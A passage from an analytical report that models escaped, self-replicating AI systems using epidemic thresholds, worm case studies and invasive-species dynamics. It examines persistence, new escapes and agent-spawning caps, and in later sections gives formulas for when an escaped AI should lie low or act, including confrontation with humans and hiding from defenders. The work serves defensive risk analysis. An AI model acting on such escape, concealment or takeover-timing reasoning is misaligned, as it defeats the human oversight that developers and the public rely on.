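The same value of *R* can thus produce either a lasting infection or a temporary one. Which one occurs depends on whether vulnerable computers keep becoming available, either because owners clean infected machines without fixing the flaw or because people connect new vulnerable ones.

### Connections and hubs

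In the model so far, every copy can reach every vulnerable computer. In a real network, each computer connects to only some of the others, and the pattern of connections changes the threshold.

Researchers describe the pattern of connections with a matrix, a table with a row and a column for every computer. It contains a 1 where two computers are connected and a 0 elsewhere. The *largest eigenvalue* of this matrix measures how quickly the number of routes grows with their length. If every computer has 10 connections, there are 10 routes of one step from any computer, 100 of two steps and 1,000 of three, counting those that double back. Each step multiplies the number of routes by 10, so the largest eigenvalue is 10.

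The threshold is 1 divided by this eigenvalue, a definition that *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) still uses. Here *β* now stands for the rate of spread along a single connection, and the infection dies out when *β*/*δ* is below the threshold. With 10 connections per computer, it dies out if it spreads along each connection at less than a tenth of the removal rate. Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2010), in *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?*, multiply *β*/*δ* by the eigenvalue and treat the result as roughly a version of *R* for any network.

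Hubs can make the eigenvalue much larger than the average number of connections. If one hub is connected to 10,000 computers that have no other connections, the average computer has about two connections, but the largest eigenvalue is √10,000, or 100. An infection can persist there if it spreads along each connection at just over 1% of the removal rate. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras explain that it persists because an infected hub infects many of its neighbours, and one of them reinfects the hub after somebody cleans it. In a larger network, the hub and its neighbours then act as a permanent source of infection for all the other computers.

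A *scale-free* network has a few hubs with far more connections than the average computer, and the internet is roughly scale-free. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), the physicists Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found that the threshold for spread falls toward zero as such a network grows, so an infection can persist in a large enough network however slowly it spreads.

However, a slow infection persists only at a very low level. In their model, the infected share is approximately 2*e*^(−1/(3*λ*)), where *λ* is *β*/*δ*. That is roughly 7% when *λ* is 0.1 and 0.25% when *λ* is 0.05, so halving the rate of spread makes the infected share almost thirty times smaller.

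These results depend on reinfection. Prakash and colleagues claimed that the largest eigenvalue sets the threshold in all the standard models, including the one with immunity. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras tested this by simulating a network with hubs. With immunity, the threshold stayed near 0.31, whereas the threshold calculated from the eigenvalue was between 0.06 and 0.11, depending on network size. The two differ because a hub that can be infected only once cannot keep the infection going.

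An outbreak above the threshold may also fail to spread widely. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* considers a ring, where each computer has two neighbours and the eigenvalue is 2. If computers become immune after recovering, an outbreak on the ring stays small even above the threshold, because it ends once it fails to infect the next computer in each direction. The threshold is therefore more reliable for predicting that an outbreak will end than for predicting that it will spread widely.

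For an escaped AI, the hubs might be package stores, cloud companies and widely used software suppliers. Large suppliers tend to have security staff, which ordinary users lack, but the models usually assume that defenders clean every computer at the same rate. If defenders instead clean the hub with 10,000 connections a hundred times as fast as the other computers, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%. The vanishing threshold is therefore a weaker reason to expect an AI to persist than it first appears, but it is still a good reason to protect hubs.

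### How computer worms spread

Computer worms are a real-world test of these models because they also copy themselves without human help. Code Red, which spread in mid-2001, doubled about every 37 minutes. Slammer, which appeared in January 2003, initially doubled every 8.5 seconds and infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within 10 minutes (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*).

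Slammer reached at least 75,000 computers. If it had kept up its initial speed, it could have spread from one computer to 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. Its growth slowed partly because vulnerable computers became scarcer, as the models predict. David Moore told ScienceBlog that the worm also slowed its own growth by sending out so many copies that it clogged the available bandwidth.

No large AI model could spread at anything like this speed. Slammer was 376 bytes long, while O'Reilly expected an AI system to send 100 gigabytes for each new copy, more than 250 million times as much. Spreading fast also doesn't mean a program will persist. A researcher told IT World Canada that Slammer was easy to remove by restarting the server, patching it or closing the port the worm used.

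Conficker was slower and lasted far longer. It appeared in November 2008 and exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched, but a third of computers still lacked the patch by January 2009. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, followed the worm in 62 countries for almost six years. Infections grew, levelled off around 2010 and 2011, and then declined gradually. At the peak, infected machines amounted to 0.1% of broadband subscribers in the median country, and between 0.01% and over 1% across all the countries. These figures are underestimates, because the researchers counted only the addresses they saw in an average hour.

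By then Conficker's creators had lost control of most of the infected machines and abandoned them. Yet the number of infections fell by only 37% a year in the median country, and nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. At that rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one. Conficker was declining rather than in a stable state, but a transient stage this long would look permanent to almost anyone dealing with it.

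Some of the persistence came from reinfection. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, noted that organizations had found machines infected again after cleaning and restarting them. But Asghari and colleagues described the growth and decline with simple curves instead of an epidemic model. The basic epidemic models assume constant rates, which is not realistic over six years. For some countries, different combinations of rates also fitted the data equally well, even with years of daily records on a worm that nobody was updating any more.

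The closest real case of a stable bounded state is probably Mozi, a botnet of routers, video recorders and other connected devices that first appeared in 2019. In late 2023, someone sent it an update designed to shut it down, and many people considered it finished. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen found it still spreading in 2025, with an average of 12,501 infected devices a day. Earlier studies had found about 17,000 in 2022 and between 10,000 and 20,000 in 2019. Nobody appears to have maintained Mozi since the shutdown, and the newest flaw it exploits dates from 2022.

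Half of Mozi infections last less than 10.4 hours, and the mean is about two days. At that rate, the infected population would have replaced itself roughly 150 times during the 10-month study. If each infection had led to an average of 0.99 new ones instead of 1, the population would have shrunk by more than three-quarters. Mozi is very unlikely to have stayed so close to 1 by accident. The SIS model explains why it did: when the infected population shrinks, more devices are free to be infected, so each infection leads to more new ones, and the reverse happens when it grows. New devices also add to the supply of vulnerable ones. In September 2025, infections in Pakistan rose sharply, and the researchers suspect that someone had connected a batch of old, vulnerable equipment.

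Computer viruses commonly persisted at low levels even decades ago. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani examined records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000. Many disappeared within two months. The survivors each infected only a tiny fraction of computers but typically lasted 7 to 14 months, even though antivirus software that could remove them was usually available within days or weeks.

That fraction is hard to explain with the simplest SIS model. If all computers are vulnerable, an infected share of 0.1% requires an *R* of 1.001, and it would be a strange coincidence for one virus after another to be so close to the threshold. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani explained the low share by the presence of hubs in the network. Asghari and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for Conficker: it ran out of unprotected machines. Their explanation is more relevant to AI because so few computers can run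 a large model.

### Why *R* would change during an AI outbreak

A worm like Slammer does the same thing on every computer it infects. AI copies could change their behavior during an outbreak, in which case no single value of *R* would describe the whole outbreak.

Copies can improve by passing on what they learn. In Zhou and Freeman's experiment, the notes that copies passed on nearly doubled the success rate at best. If nothing else changed, an improvement of that size would raise *R* from 0.7 to 1.3, and a dying outbreak would begin to grow. Conficker's human developers had to improve it themselves, and within about two months of its appearance they released a version that could also spread through USB devices and weak passwords. An AI system could make such changes itself, but defenders would also be learning how to find it and pushing *R* back down.

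Copies can also choose their targets. Slammer tried addresses at random and wasted most of its attempts. *The math behind Flash Worms* cites a 2004 simulation in which a similar worm that started with a list of vulnerable computers infected 95% of a million computers in 510 milliseconds. An AI system would need much longer to install itself, but it too could gain a lot by researching its targets first.

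Coordination is harder to fit into the models, which treat copies as independent. Copies that communicate can divide up targets and warn each other about defenders. But they may also share a weakness, such as a single provider or a flaw in their common software, and could then all disappear at once. Suppose the number of copies doubles every generation, but each generation also carries a 20% chance that someone shuts them all down. The average number of copies grows by 60% per generation, which is above the threshold for spread, yet the chance that any copy still exists after 10 generations is only about 11%.

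The supply of suitable servers could also limit the spread of AI, much as network capacity can limit an infection. Meloni, Arenas and Moreno (2009), in *Traffic-driven Epidemic Spreading in Finite-size Scale-Free Networks*, found that when a network can carry only so much traffic, congestion slows an infection and caps its size. If 1,000 poorly defended servers can run a model and its *R* is 1.25, the SIS model predicts about 200 copies. If a smaller model of equal ability could run on 100,000 such servers, the same *R* would give about 20,000 copies, and *R* would probably be higher because suitable servers would be easier to find. An outbreak could therefore stay bounded for years and then grow when models became more efficient.

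A population of copies might also be unable to grow from very small numbers, as with some invasive species, or the copies might deliberately limit their spread to avoid attention. Either would make *R* depend on how many copies already exist.

### New arrivals from controlled AI

An AI system can remain outside human control without an *R* above 1 if new copies keep escaping. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, found something similar in a model of the AI labour that builds new AI. Under its central assumptions, the uncooperative share of that labour settles at about 25%, partly because cooperative AI keeps producing some uncooperative AI by accident. The model isn't about escaped copies, but EleutherAI calls for estimates of reproduction numbers, including for autonomous replication.

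Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, applies the idea directly to unauthorized copies. Let *U* be their number, *b* the average number of successors each one leaves in the next generation, and *F* the number of new escapes per generation. Then

next generation's *U* = *bU* + *F*.

If *b* is below 1 and *F* is constant, *U* settles at *F*/(1 − *b*). With *b* = 0.8 and one new escape per generation, an average of five unauthorized copies exist at any time, even though every lineage dies out. This is a second way for unauthorized copies to persist in bounded numbers, and defenders can miss it if they only check whether each outbreak ends. If the authorized population keeps growing and produces escapes in proportion to its size, the number of unauthorized copies grows too.

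Cadotte also shows how a population can grow even when tests of its parts suggest that it should shrink. Two lineages may each decline alone but grow when they help each other. Alternating between two controls can also fail even if either would work by itself. Suppose one control stops copies on hijacked machines from reproducing but lets each copy on a rented machine leave two on hijacked ones, while the other control does the reverse. Under either control alone, the population dies out within two generations. If defenders switch between them at the wrong moments, the population doubles each generation.

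Selection can have the same effect. If 9,900 of 10,000 copies have an *R* of 0.9 and the other 100 have an *R* of 1.1, the average is about 0.9, and the total falls for 23 generations, to fewer than 1,800. By then half of the remaining copies have the higher *R*, and the total starts to rise. For most of that time, defenders who watched only the total would have thought they were winning.

The mathematics is sound and mostly well established, but the paper lacks data, and Cadotte says that applying the results requires evidence about how agents actually reproduce. The simple equation also assumes unlimited suitable hardware, so its predictions of unlimited growth hold only while there are plenty of free servers. The paper's most useful contribution is to identify the rate of new escapes as something developers should measure separately from *R*. Developers may find this rate easier to estimate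 than *R*, because escapes begin on their own computers.

*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) considers agents that can start other agents. Each agent makes a fixed number of attempts to do so, and the software around it approves each attempt with a fixed probability. If each agent makes 8 attempts, its average number of successors stays below 1 only when the software approves fewer than one attempt in eight. Refusing most requests may therefore not be enough to stop the spread.

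In Takashita's simulations, an outbreak counted as an escape if it reached 100,000 agents. None escaped when agents averaged 0.9 successors. Between 21% and 33% escaped at an average of 1.1, and between 65% and 89% at 1.5, depending on how many attempts each agent made. The constant-rate model at the beginning of this section gives 9% and 33% for the same averages, because in that model some copies make many successors while others make none. Even a precise estimate of *R* would therefore leave the odds of early extinction quite uncertain.

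Takashita concludes that denial is unnecessary below the threshold and insufficient above it. The first claim goes too far, because an average of 0.95 successors per agent still gives 20 agents in total, which could do serious damage before the last one stopped. In practice, an agent can also ask again after a refusal. If it makes 80 attempts instead of 8, spread crosses the threshold once the software approves more than one in 80.

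A limit on the total number of agents works better. When agents averaged 2 successors each, about 90% of outbreaks escaped without a limit, and none did with a cap of 4,096 agents. The result with the cap is true almost by definition, since 4,096 agents can't become 100,000, but a cap is still good advice for a developer, which can enforce it on its own computers. After a full escape, nobody can enforce a cap, and the only comparable limit is the supply of suitable hardware.

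## Invasive-species models and populations that stop spreading

The basic epidemic models assume that a single copy can start an outbreak and that vulnerable computers are interchangeable. Ecologists who study invasive species often drop both assumptions, because some species cannot grow from very small numbers and most live in habitat that varies from place to place. In the resulting models, a population can stop spreading even when it could survive in the adjacent habitat. Ecologists did not build these models for AI, and nobody has tested whether they apply to escaped AI systems.

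### Populations that need a minimum size

An *Allee effect* occurs when individuals do worse because there are too few of them. Animals may fail to find mates, plants may get fewer visits from pollinators, and predators may pick off prey that would be safe in a herd. If the effect is strong, the population shrinks whenever it falls below a certain density, even in good habitat. According to the review *The spread of non‐native species*, this threshold matters most at the edge of an invasion, where numbers are low.

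A simple equation for such a population is

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(*N*/*A* − 1)(1 − *N*/*K*),

where *N* is the population, *A* the minimum viable size, *K* the number the habitat can support, and *r* the pace of change. Below *A*, the first bracket is negative and the population shrinks. Between *A* and *K*, both brackets are positive and it grows.

Suppose *A* is 100, *K* is 10,000 and *r* is 0.1 per year. A population of 80 loses about 1.6 individuals a year and eventually dies out, while one of 120 gains about 2.4 a year and eventually grows to 10,000. A population of exactly 100 would stay constant in theory, but a single birth or death would start it growing or shrinking, so no size between zero and 10,000 is stable.

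Within a single habitat, an Allee effect therefore makes a small, lasting population less likely and removal easier. If people reduce the 10,000 to 90, the remaining 90 die out on their own, whereas in the SIS model with *R* above 1 they would probably grow back. But removing 95% would not be enough, because the remaining 500 would recover.

### How an invasion can halt

*Allee Effects, Invasion Pinning, and Species' Borders* (Keitt, Lewis and Holt, 2001) examines whether an Allee effect could keep a species within a fixed range when the habitat outside is just as good. In unbroken habitat it almost never can. The edge of the population moves at a speed proportional to 1/2 − *A*/*K*, where *A* is the density below which the population shrinks and *K* is the density the habitat can sustain. The edge advances if *A* is less than half of *K*, retreats if *A* is more than half, and stands still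 only if *A* is exactly half.

Patchy habitat gives a different result. Keitt and colleagues modelled a row of identical patches, with a fixed share of each patch's population moving to the neighbouring patches. If that share is small enough, a full patch sends too few individuals to establish a population in the empty patch next to it, and the invasion halts even though individuals keep crossing. This is called *invasion pinning*. It is certain to occur if the full patch can replace the individuals that leave, and if the yearly arrivals from it are fewer than the largest yearly loss that a population below the threshold suffers.

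In the example with a threshold of 100, a population below the threshold loses at most 2.5 individuals a year, when it numbers about 50. If the full patch next door sends two migrants a year, the population at the new site grows to about 28 and stays there, because its losses then equal its arrivals. If the full patch sends three, arrivals always exceed losses. The population takes about a century to reach 100 and then fills the site within about 20 years.

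The border at two migrants a year is stable in the sense used for escaped AI systems. If a disaster killed 90% of the residents, the remaining 1,000 would recover. If 30 extra migrants reached the new site in one year, the population there would shrink back. Fifty extra migrants would push it past the threshold above which it keeps growing, which the steady arrivals have lowered from 100 to about 72. Raising the original threshold, *A*, to 2,500 would make the border much harder to cross, and the invasion would halt as long as fewer than about 55 migrants arrived each year.

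The position of such a border depends on history. In one simulation by Keitt and colleagues, a single empty patch between occupied ones filled up, a gap of two took much longer to fill, and a gap of three stayed empty permanently. In another, a species placed at random on a grid of patches did not spread if it initially occupied less than about 11% of them, but above that level it took over the whole grid. A pest could therefore seem harmless after every small introduction until enough introductions had accumulated. A few unusually good years can also push a border outward, and it may stay there after conditions return to normal.

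There is less evidence for pinning in nature than in theory. Keitt and colleagues suggest the western tussock moth as a possible case, because its outbreaks stay confined although the shrub it eats grows beyond them. The moths do not travel far, but the parasitic insects that attack them do, and these and other predators easily control the few moths outside the outbreak. Other models, however, explain the same pattern without patches. *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth, Lymantria dispar* (Vercken, Kramer and colleagues, 2011) tested the prediction that a population must occupy a minimum area to persist, using data from 1996 to 2008 on the gypsy moth's advance through the United States. The results consistently supported an effect of this kind, which is good evidence for a threshold but does not show that a whole invasion can stop.

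A border can also form without an Allee effect. *Theoretical models of species' borders* (Holt, Keitt and colleagues, 2005) describes how a species' range can end because birth and death rates change from place to place. A species may live wherever births outnumber deaths and also have a fringe population outside that area that would die out if newcomers stopped arriving.

### How often introduced species spread

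The best-known estimate of how often introduced species spread is the *tens rule*, which Williamson and Fitter formulated in 1996. It holds that about 10% of introduced species establish themselves and about 10% of those become invasive, or 1% overall. A report by the US National Academies gives the same 10% figure for the share of insects that establish themselves in a new range. The figure was about 33% for insects that people carefully chose to control pests, so a good match between species and habitat helps considerably.

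Later studies have mostly found higher rates. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, found that about half of the vertebrates introduced between the two continents established themselves and about half of those spread, or about 25% overall compared with the 1% implied by the tens rule. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024), in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, used data on more than 12,000 plant species. On average, 17% to 25% of established plants became invasive, according to NE CASC's *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), a summary from their research centre. The rate was as low as 7.2% on some mainlands and as high as 33% on tropical islands.

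Some of this disagreement comes from missing records. Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff (2012), in *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain*, point out that many failed introductions go unreported, which makes success look more common than it is. Williamson helped create the tens rule, so he had a stake in this, but the objection is sound. It applies more to the share of introduced species that establish themselves than to the share of established plants that become invasive.

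For escaped AI systems, the missing records may bias the estimate the other way. Developers found many of the 2026 incidents by searching their own logs, and such a search would miss a system that escaped without leaving traces. The known cases may therefore make failure look more common than it is.

These percentages don't apply directly to AI, but they illustrate how much the number of attempts matters. If each introduction had a 1% chance of causing an invasion, 100 independent introductions would have a 63% chance of causing at least one. If each had a 25% chance, ten would have a 94% chance.

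*Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, a systematic review, found that the number of founders affects an introduction's success most between 10 and 100 individuals. An Allee effect would explain this, but so would chance, because even in epidemic models with no minimum population, a larger starting group is less likely to die out early.

### Lag phases

Many invasions begin with a period of slow population growth and limited spread. *Living on the Edge*, a review of how invasions advance, calls this the *lag phase*. An Allee effect can make it last for decades. In the example above, a population of 120 needs about 11 years to reach 200 and another 6 to reach 1,000, but only about 17 more months to reach 9,000. A population of 101 would first need 29 years to reach 120. The simple equation probably exaggerates the final burst, because it has growth per individual rising until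 the habitat is about half full.

A lag can have causes other than a threshold. Ordinary exponential growth looks slow at first, because a doubling from 5 to 10 is much harder to notice than one from 5,000 to 10,000. A species may also spread slowly until it adapts to its new surroundings or people change the habitat.

An AI population could go through the same stages much faster. If *r* were 0.1 per week instead of per year, the 11 years would become 11 weeks and the 17 months would become 10 days. Several quiet months after an escape would therefore be weak evidence that the system could not spread. People would learn more by measuring whether each copy was becoming better at making new ones.

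### Eradication and the size of the infested area

Invasive species can be removed if people act early enough, but *Progress toward Environmental Weed Eradication in New Zealand* describes weed eradication as "often prescribed but seldom achieved". It notes that few studies assess all of a single agency's eradication programmes. One exception it cites is Rejmánek and Pitcairn (2002), which examined 53 infestations of 18 weed species that California's agriculture department had tried to eradicate.

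| Infested area at the start | Eradicated | Still in progress | Average work per eradication | Average work so far on unfinished cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 hectares | 13 | 2 | 63 hours | 174 hours |
| 0.1 to 1 hectare | 3 | 4 | 180 hours | 277 hours |
| 1 to 100 hectares | 5 | 9 | 1,496 hours | 1,577 hours |
| 101 to 1,000 hectares | 3 | 10 | 1,845 hours | 17,194 hours |
| Over 1,000 hectares | 0 | 4 | None completed | 42,751 hours |

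At an estimated $96 per hour of work, an eradication in the smallest group cost about $6,000 on average, while each unfinished case in the largest group had already cost about $4.1 million. The European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization concludes from these data that eradication below one hectare is almost always possible. That is slightly too optimistic, because the department had finished only 16 of the 22 cases of that size, though it may have completed the others later.

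The area in the table includes all the land that people had to search, and the plants themselves often covered much less. In each of the three successes above 100 hectares, less than one hectare needed treatment, so people succeeded against widely scattered weeds only when there were few of them. According to EPPO, the feasibility of eradication also depends on how easy the weed is to detect, its biology and the logistics of reaching it.

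Control can be useful even when it fails to eradicate a species. Over 45 years, a campaign against the parasitic weed *Striga asiatica* in North and South Carolina reduced the infested area from 20,000 square kilometres to 28, about 0.1% of the original area, at a cost of more than $250 million.

For an escaped AI, the closest equivalent of the infested area is probably the set of computers that people would have to search. Ten copies take the same work to delete whether they are in one data centre or scattered across thirty possible countries, but they take much more work to find in the second case. Programs can search computers automatically, so the effort may rise more slowly than it does for weeds, provided that the owners allow the search. California treats a weed as eradicated after three years without a plant, but no such waiting period would be safe for an AI, because somebody could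 start a forgotten copy of a model's weights decades later, whereas seeds eventually die in the soil.

### What could give an AI a minimum population

The usual biological causes of an Allee effect do not apply to AI. A copy does not need a mate, and one file can be copied any number of times. If an AI population needs a minimum size to survive, the reason will be the resources that the copies need or people's efforts to remove them.

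Income is the clearest case, because some costs are the same however many agents are running. The 20 servers in the earlier example of a 10-trillion-parameter model would cost roughly $12,000 a day to rent, whether they ran one agent or 260. If each agent earned $100 a day, the system would need 120 agents to break even. But it could start all of them almost immediately, so the real threshold is having enough money to cover the rent until income arrives, which would be about $360,000 if that took a month. An agent that runs on one cheap server has almost no such threshold.

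Hardware requirements can also set a minimum number of machines. When Zhou and Freeman divided a model among 15 TV boxes, the copy needed all 15 to work. A system that spread this way could not run a copy on 14 hijacked boxes, and a running copy would stop if it lost one box and had no spare.

Defenders may create a population threshold because they can deal with only so many cases at once. Keitt and colleagues describe how cicadas emerge together in such numbers that birds cannot eat them all, although birds can devastate a small group. Suppose defenders can find and remove up to 10 copies of an AI a month, and each copy makes a new one every 10 months. A population below 100 copies dies out because removal outpaces copying, while one above 100 keeps growing. Doubling the defenders' capacity would double the threshold to 200.

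The need for secrecy could favor either large or small populations. A larger population can spread the fixed costs of front companies and spare accounts over more copies. But a few copies attract less attention than thousands, so *R* could be highest when the population is small, the reverse of an Allee effect. Growth would then stop once copies were removed as fast as they were made, leaving a lasting, bounded population even if the system never chose to lie low.

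### Whether a border could hold against an AI

For an AI, the patches in these models might be countries, cloud companies or the customers of one software supplier. Separate networks and new identity checks could make each patch hard to enter, as empty land is hard for a moth to colonize. A system might then be well established in one country but repeatedly fail to gain a foothold in the next, even if the second country's defences were no better. Those failures would not show that the second country could stop a larger attempt.

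The comparison is weakest on movement. In the model by Keitt and colleagues, migrants leave at a fixed rate, go in random directions and reach only the neighbouring patches. An AI system could choose its target from anywhere on the internet and save up its resources for one attempt. In the example with a threshold of 100, two migrants a year would never establish a population, but a single group of 200 would. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a species can avoid Allee effects altogether if it advances or retreats to keep its density high enough at the edge of its range. An AI system that coordinated its copies might be able to do something similar.

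Pinning would therefore stop a capable AI only if a new site needed more money, hardware or copies than the whole system could assemble. This is plausible for a very large model soon after an escape, but much less so for a small model or a system with a steady income.

Differences between places are a better reason to expect a lasting local presence. *R* could be above 1 in countries with many poorly maintained servers and below 1 in countries that patch and monitor theirs. Copies would keep arriving in the better-defended countries and maintain a limited population there, much as new escapes do in Cadotte's equation. The system would be present worldwide but would depend on a few places, and removing it from those would also end it everywhere else.

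Such a balance could end even if the AI's behavior stayed the same. More efficient models would make each new place easier to enter, and places where *R* had been just below 1 might then sustain their own populations.

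## Whether an escaped AI would expand at once or lie low

In the models of diseases and invasive species, copies spread whenever conditions allow, but an AI system that plans ahead could hold back. It might stay on a few servers for a year because it expected to spread more successfully later, and its small size would then be weak evidence of how far it could spread. Whether waiting makes sense depends on how the system's prospects change over time and how likely defenders are to find it in the meantime.

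### A rule for when to act

Suppose an escaped system gets one attempt to spread generally. Let *p*(*t*) be its chance of success if it acts at time *t*, and *h* the rate at which defenders find and remove it while it waits. Its chance of surviving until *t* is *e*^(−*ht*), so a plan to act at *t* has an overall chance of success of

*p*(*t*)*e*^(−*ht*).

This rises with *t* as long as *p*′(*t*) − *hp*(*t*) is positive, where *p*′(*t*) is the rate at which *p* grows. The system should therefore wait while

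*p*′(*t*)/*p*(*t*) > *h*,

which means while its chance of success grows proportionally faster than *h*.

Suppose *h*, the risk of removal, is 5% a month and the system would have a 10% chance of success if it acted today. If its chance of success grows by 10% a month, each month of waiting multiplies its overall chance by 1.10 × 0.95, or 1.045. Waiting a year then raises the overall chance from 10% to 17%, despite a 46% risk of removal during that time. If its chance of success grows by only 2% a month, the multiplier is 0.969 and waiting a year lowers the overall chance to 7%, so the system would do better to act at once.

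The chance of success, *p*, can't grow by 10% a month forever, because it can't exceed 100%. Suppose its proportional growth rate is *g*(1 − *p*), which falls as *p* rises, with *g* at 10% a month. Waiting stops being worthwhile when this rate falls to *h*, so the system acts once *p* reaches 1 − *h*/*g*. If *p* starts at 10%, the results are as follows.

| Removal rate per month | How long it waits | Chance of success when it acts | Chance that it survives to act | Overall chance of success |
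|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44 months | 90% | 64% | 58% |
| 2% | 36 months | 80% | 49% | 39% |
| 5% | 22 months | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 9% | Acts at once | 10% | 100% | 10% |

Searching harder for an escaped AI makes it attack sooner, when it is weaker. This helps defenders, although an attack soon after they step up the search might make the search look like a mistake.

If better defences halve *p* at every date, *p* still grows at the same proportional rate, so the best time to act doesn't change. Gruetzemacher argues that resilient infrastructure would deter an AI system by making a takeover harder to plan, but resilience can deter only a system that has something to lose by trying.

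*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a system that earns a fixed reward for every step it keeps running, faces a fixed risk of shutdown at each step, and can end that risk by confronting people. Because nothing changes over time, its best policy is to confront them at once or never. If the risk is 1% per step and the system values each step 1% less than the one before, carrying on quietly is worth about 50 steps of reward, and running in permanent safety is worth 99.

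Saklakov assumes that a confrontation always succeeds, which overstates how attractive it would be to the system. If failure meant immediate shutdown, the system would need about a 51% chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile, even if the attempt had no other downside. A weaker system that values its own continued running could therefore lie low indefinitely, without waiting for anything. Of the cases in this section, this one most strongly supports the possibility that a loss of control could last and stay local.

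### How governments time cyberattacks

Governments face a similar decision when they discover a secret way into a rival's computers. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) describes this access by two probabilities. *Persistence* is the chance that it will still work next year if the government leaves it alone, and *stealth* is the chance that it will still work after the government uses it. The stakes vary from year to year, and the government has to choose how high they must be before it uses the access.

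In their example, the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and using the resource halves its chance of lasting another year. With a persistence of 10%, the government should use it immediately, whatever the stakes. With a persistence of 100%, it should wait until the stakes are at least 4. High stealth favours earlier use, because using the resource is less likely to expose it. Waiting is most worthwhile when a few rare events matter far more than all the others. A criminal with stolen credit card numbers has no such events to wait for, and should use the numbers as soon and for as long as possible.

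An escaped AI might do both, running small scams every day to pay for its servers while saving its best access for a rare opportunity, such as a war or a widespread power failure. People who caught it running scams might underestimate it.

Axelrod and Iliev cite figures that give a rough idea of how much acting raises the risk of discovery. Attacks that use previously unknown flaws last 312 days on average, which corresponds to a removal rate of about 10% a month. Of the hundreds of flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, other people independently rediscovered only 3% to 5% over three years, or roughly 0.1% a month. A hidden AI's risk of discovery would probably fall between these rates, because the AI has to run on computers and pay for them, while an unused flaw needs nothing. Both figures are more than a decade old, and AI systems can now look for flaws.

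An attacker can sometimes act and stay hidden. Stuxnet, a worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's nuclear enrichment plant at Natanz, escaped detection for 17 months, partly because it made the control panel show normal speeds. Saving it for later would have been risky, because it relied on four unknown software flaws and a single patch might have made it useless. An AI that could expand as discreetly as Stuxnet would have much less reason to wait.

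### What would hurry an escaped AI, and what would make it wait

The most obvious reason for an escaped AI to expand at once is that developers may release stronger models. If they keep doing so, its chance of success may fall even while its resources grow. Gruetzemacher warns that systems that expect to be replaced soon may take large risks.

A successor is less of a threat to an older AI system if it shares that system's aims. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers misaligned systems that are too weak to take over before better ones replace them. Such a system might hope that its successor wants the same things, or try to influence the successor's training. Redwood Research doubts that either would work well, because developers can change their training methods, and a system that its developer failed to align may be no better than the developer at aligning another.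 In the essay's fictional example, a model finds several security flaws in its data centre in 2028 but never tries to take over, because none offers a good enough chance of success.

An escaped AI also has reason to act early if it expects companies to patch the flaws it depends on, or if searchers are close to finding it. But hurried attacks are often done badly. According to Axelrod and Iliev, mistakes in the program that Iran used against the oil company Saudi Aramco suggested hasty preparation. The program reached 30,000 workstations but not the critical systems, which were on isolated networks, and the company finished cleaning up within four days.

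Other changes favour waiting. A system with a steady income can buy more computing each month. If hospitals, banks and power companies come to depend on AI, people will find it harder to switch everything off in an emergency. Investigators also move to other cases, and managers cut the budget for a search that has found nothing for months.

If defenders' attention will fade, waiting can be better for the system even when the simple rule favours acting, because the rule compares acting now only with acting slightly later. Suppose defenders would remove the system at 10% a month during a six-month search and at 1% a month afterwards, while its chance of success grows by 5% a month from a starting value of 10%. Under the rule, it should act during the search. But if it plans to wait three years, its overall chance of surviving and then succeeding is 23%, compared with 10% if it acts immediately.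 If the defenders kept up the search, waiting would always lower its chance.

A system could also expand briefly and then lie low. Gruetzemacher calls the period just after an escape the "self-exfiltration window", when a capable system is independent but has no backup infrastructure. If each copy has a 5% chance of being removed each month, a single copy has a 54% chance of surviving a year. With three copies that defenders must find separately, the chance that at least one survives is 90%. But the chance that defenders find at least one also rises, from 46% to 84%, and that would show them what to look for. Even a very patient system would probably want a few copies early on, so the first weeks may be the best time to detect it.

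### How long a patient system could wait

In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that an advanced AI might wait years or even decades before acting openly. Because it does not age, it could use that time to build trust and become part of energy grids, financial systems and supply chains. By the time it acted, people would depend on it too much to put up much resistance.

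Even a system that could run indefinitely can wait for decades only if its risk of removal is very low. At a removal rate of 5% a month, it would have a 0.2% chance of surviving for ten years. To have an even chance, it would need a monthly rate below 0.6%. That is plausible for the AI in Yampolskiy's scenario, because people trust it and have no reason to look for it. It is much less plausible for a system that its developer knows has escaped. The danger that an AI will wait for decades is therefore greater when people wrongly believe they control it.

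The opposite view is that waiting is too risky for an AI system. While its developer still controls it, further training may change its aims, or the company may abandon it for a newer model. It might try to escape or take over despite a poor chance of success, because its chance would be worse later. Early attempts would therefore be weaker and easier to defeat. This argument is weaker after a full escape, because the developer can no longer retrain the system and the main dangers of waiting are discovery and competition.

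*Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* gives another reason why a hidden system would struggle to benefit from waiting. The system has to hide, improve itself and gather resources, and each task interferes with the others. Large training runs and big purchases attract attention, but a system that avoids them falls behind other AI projects. It could alternate between the tasks, but this would take longer than working openly. The essay compares a rogue AI to a startup that also has to conceal its owners and its goals.

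A reader of the essay objected that companies such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines already train models without revealing any details. The author replied that the data centres presumably know who their customers are. This only partly answers the objection, because a data centre may know a customer's name without knowing who controls it or what it is training. Still, Safe Superintelligence does not have to hide its existence, whereas an escaped AI would need a front company that could withstand questions about its staff and funding.

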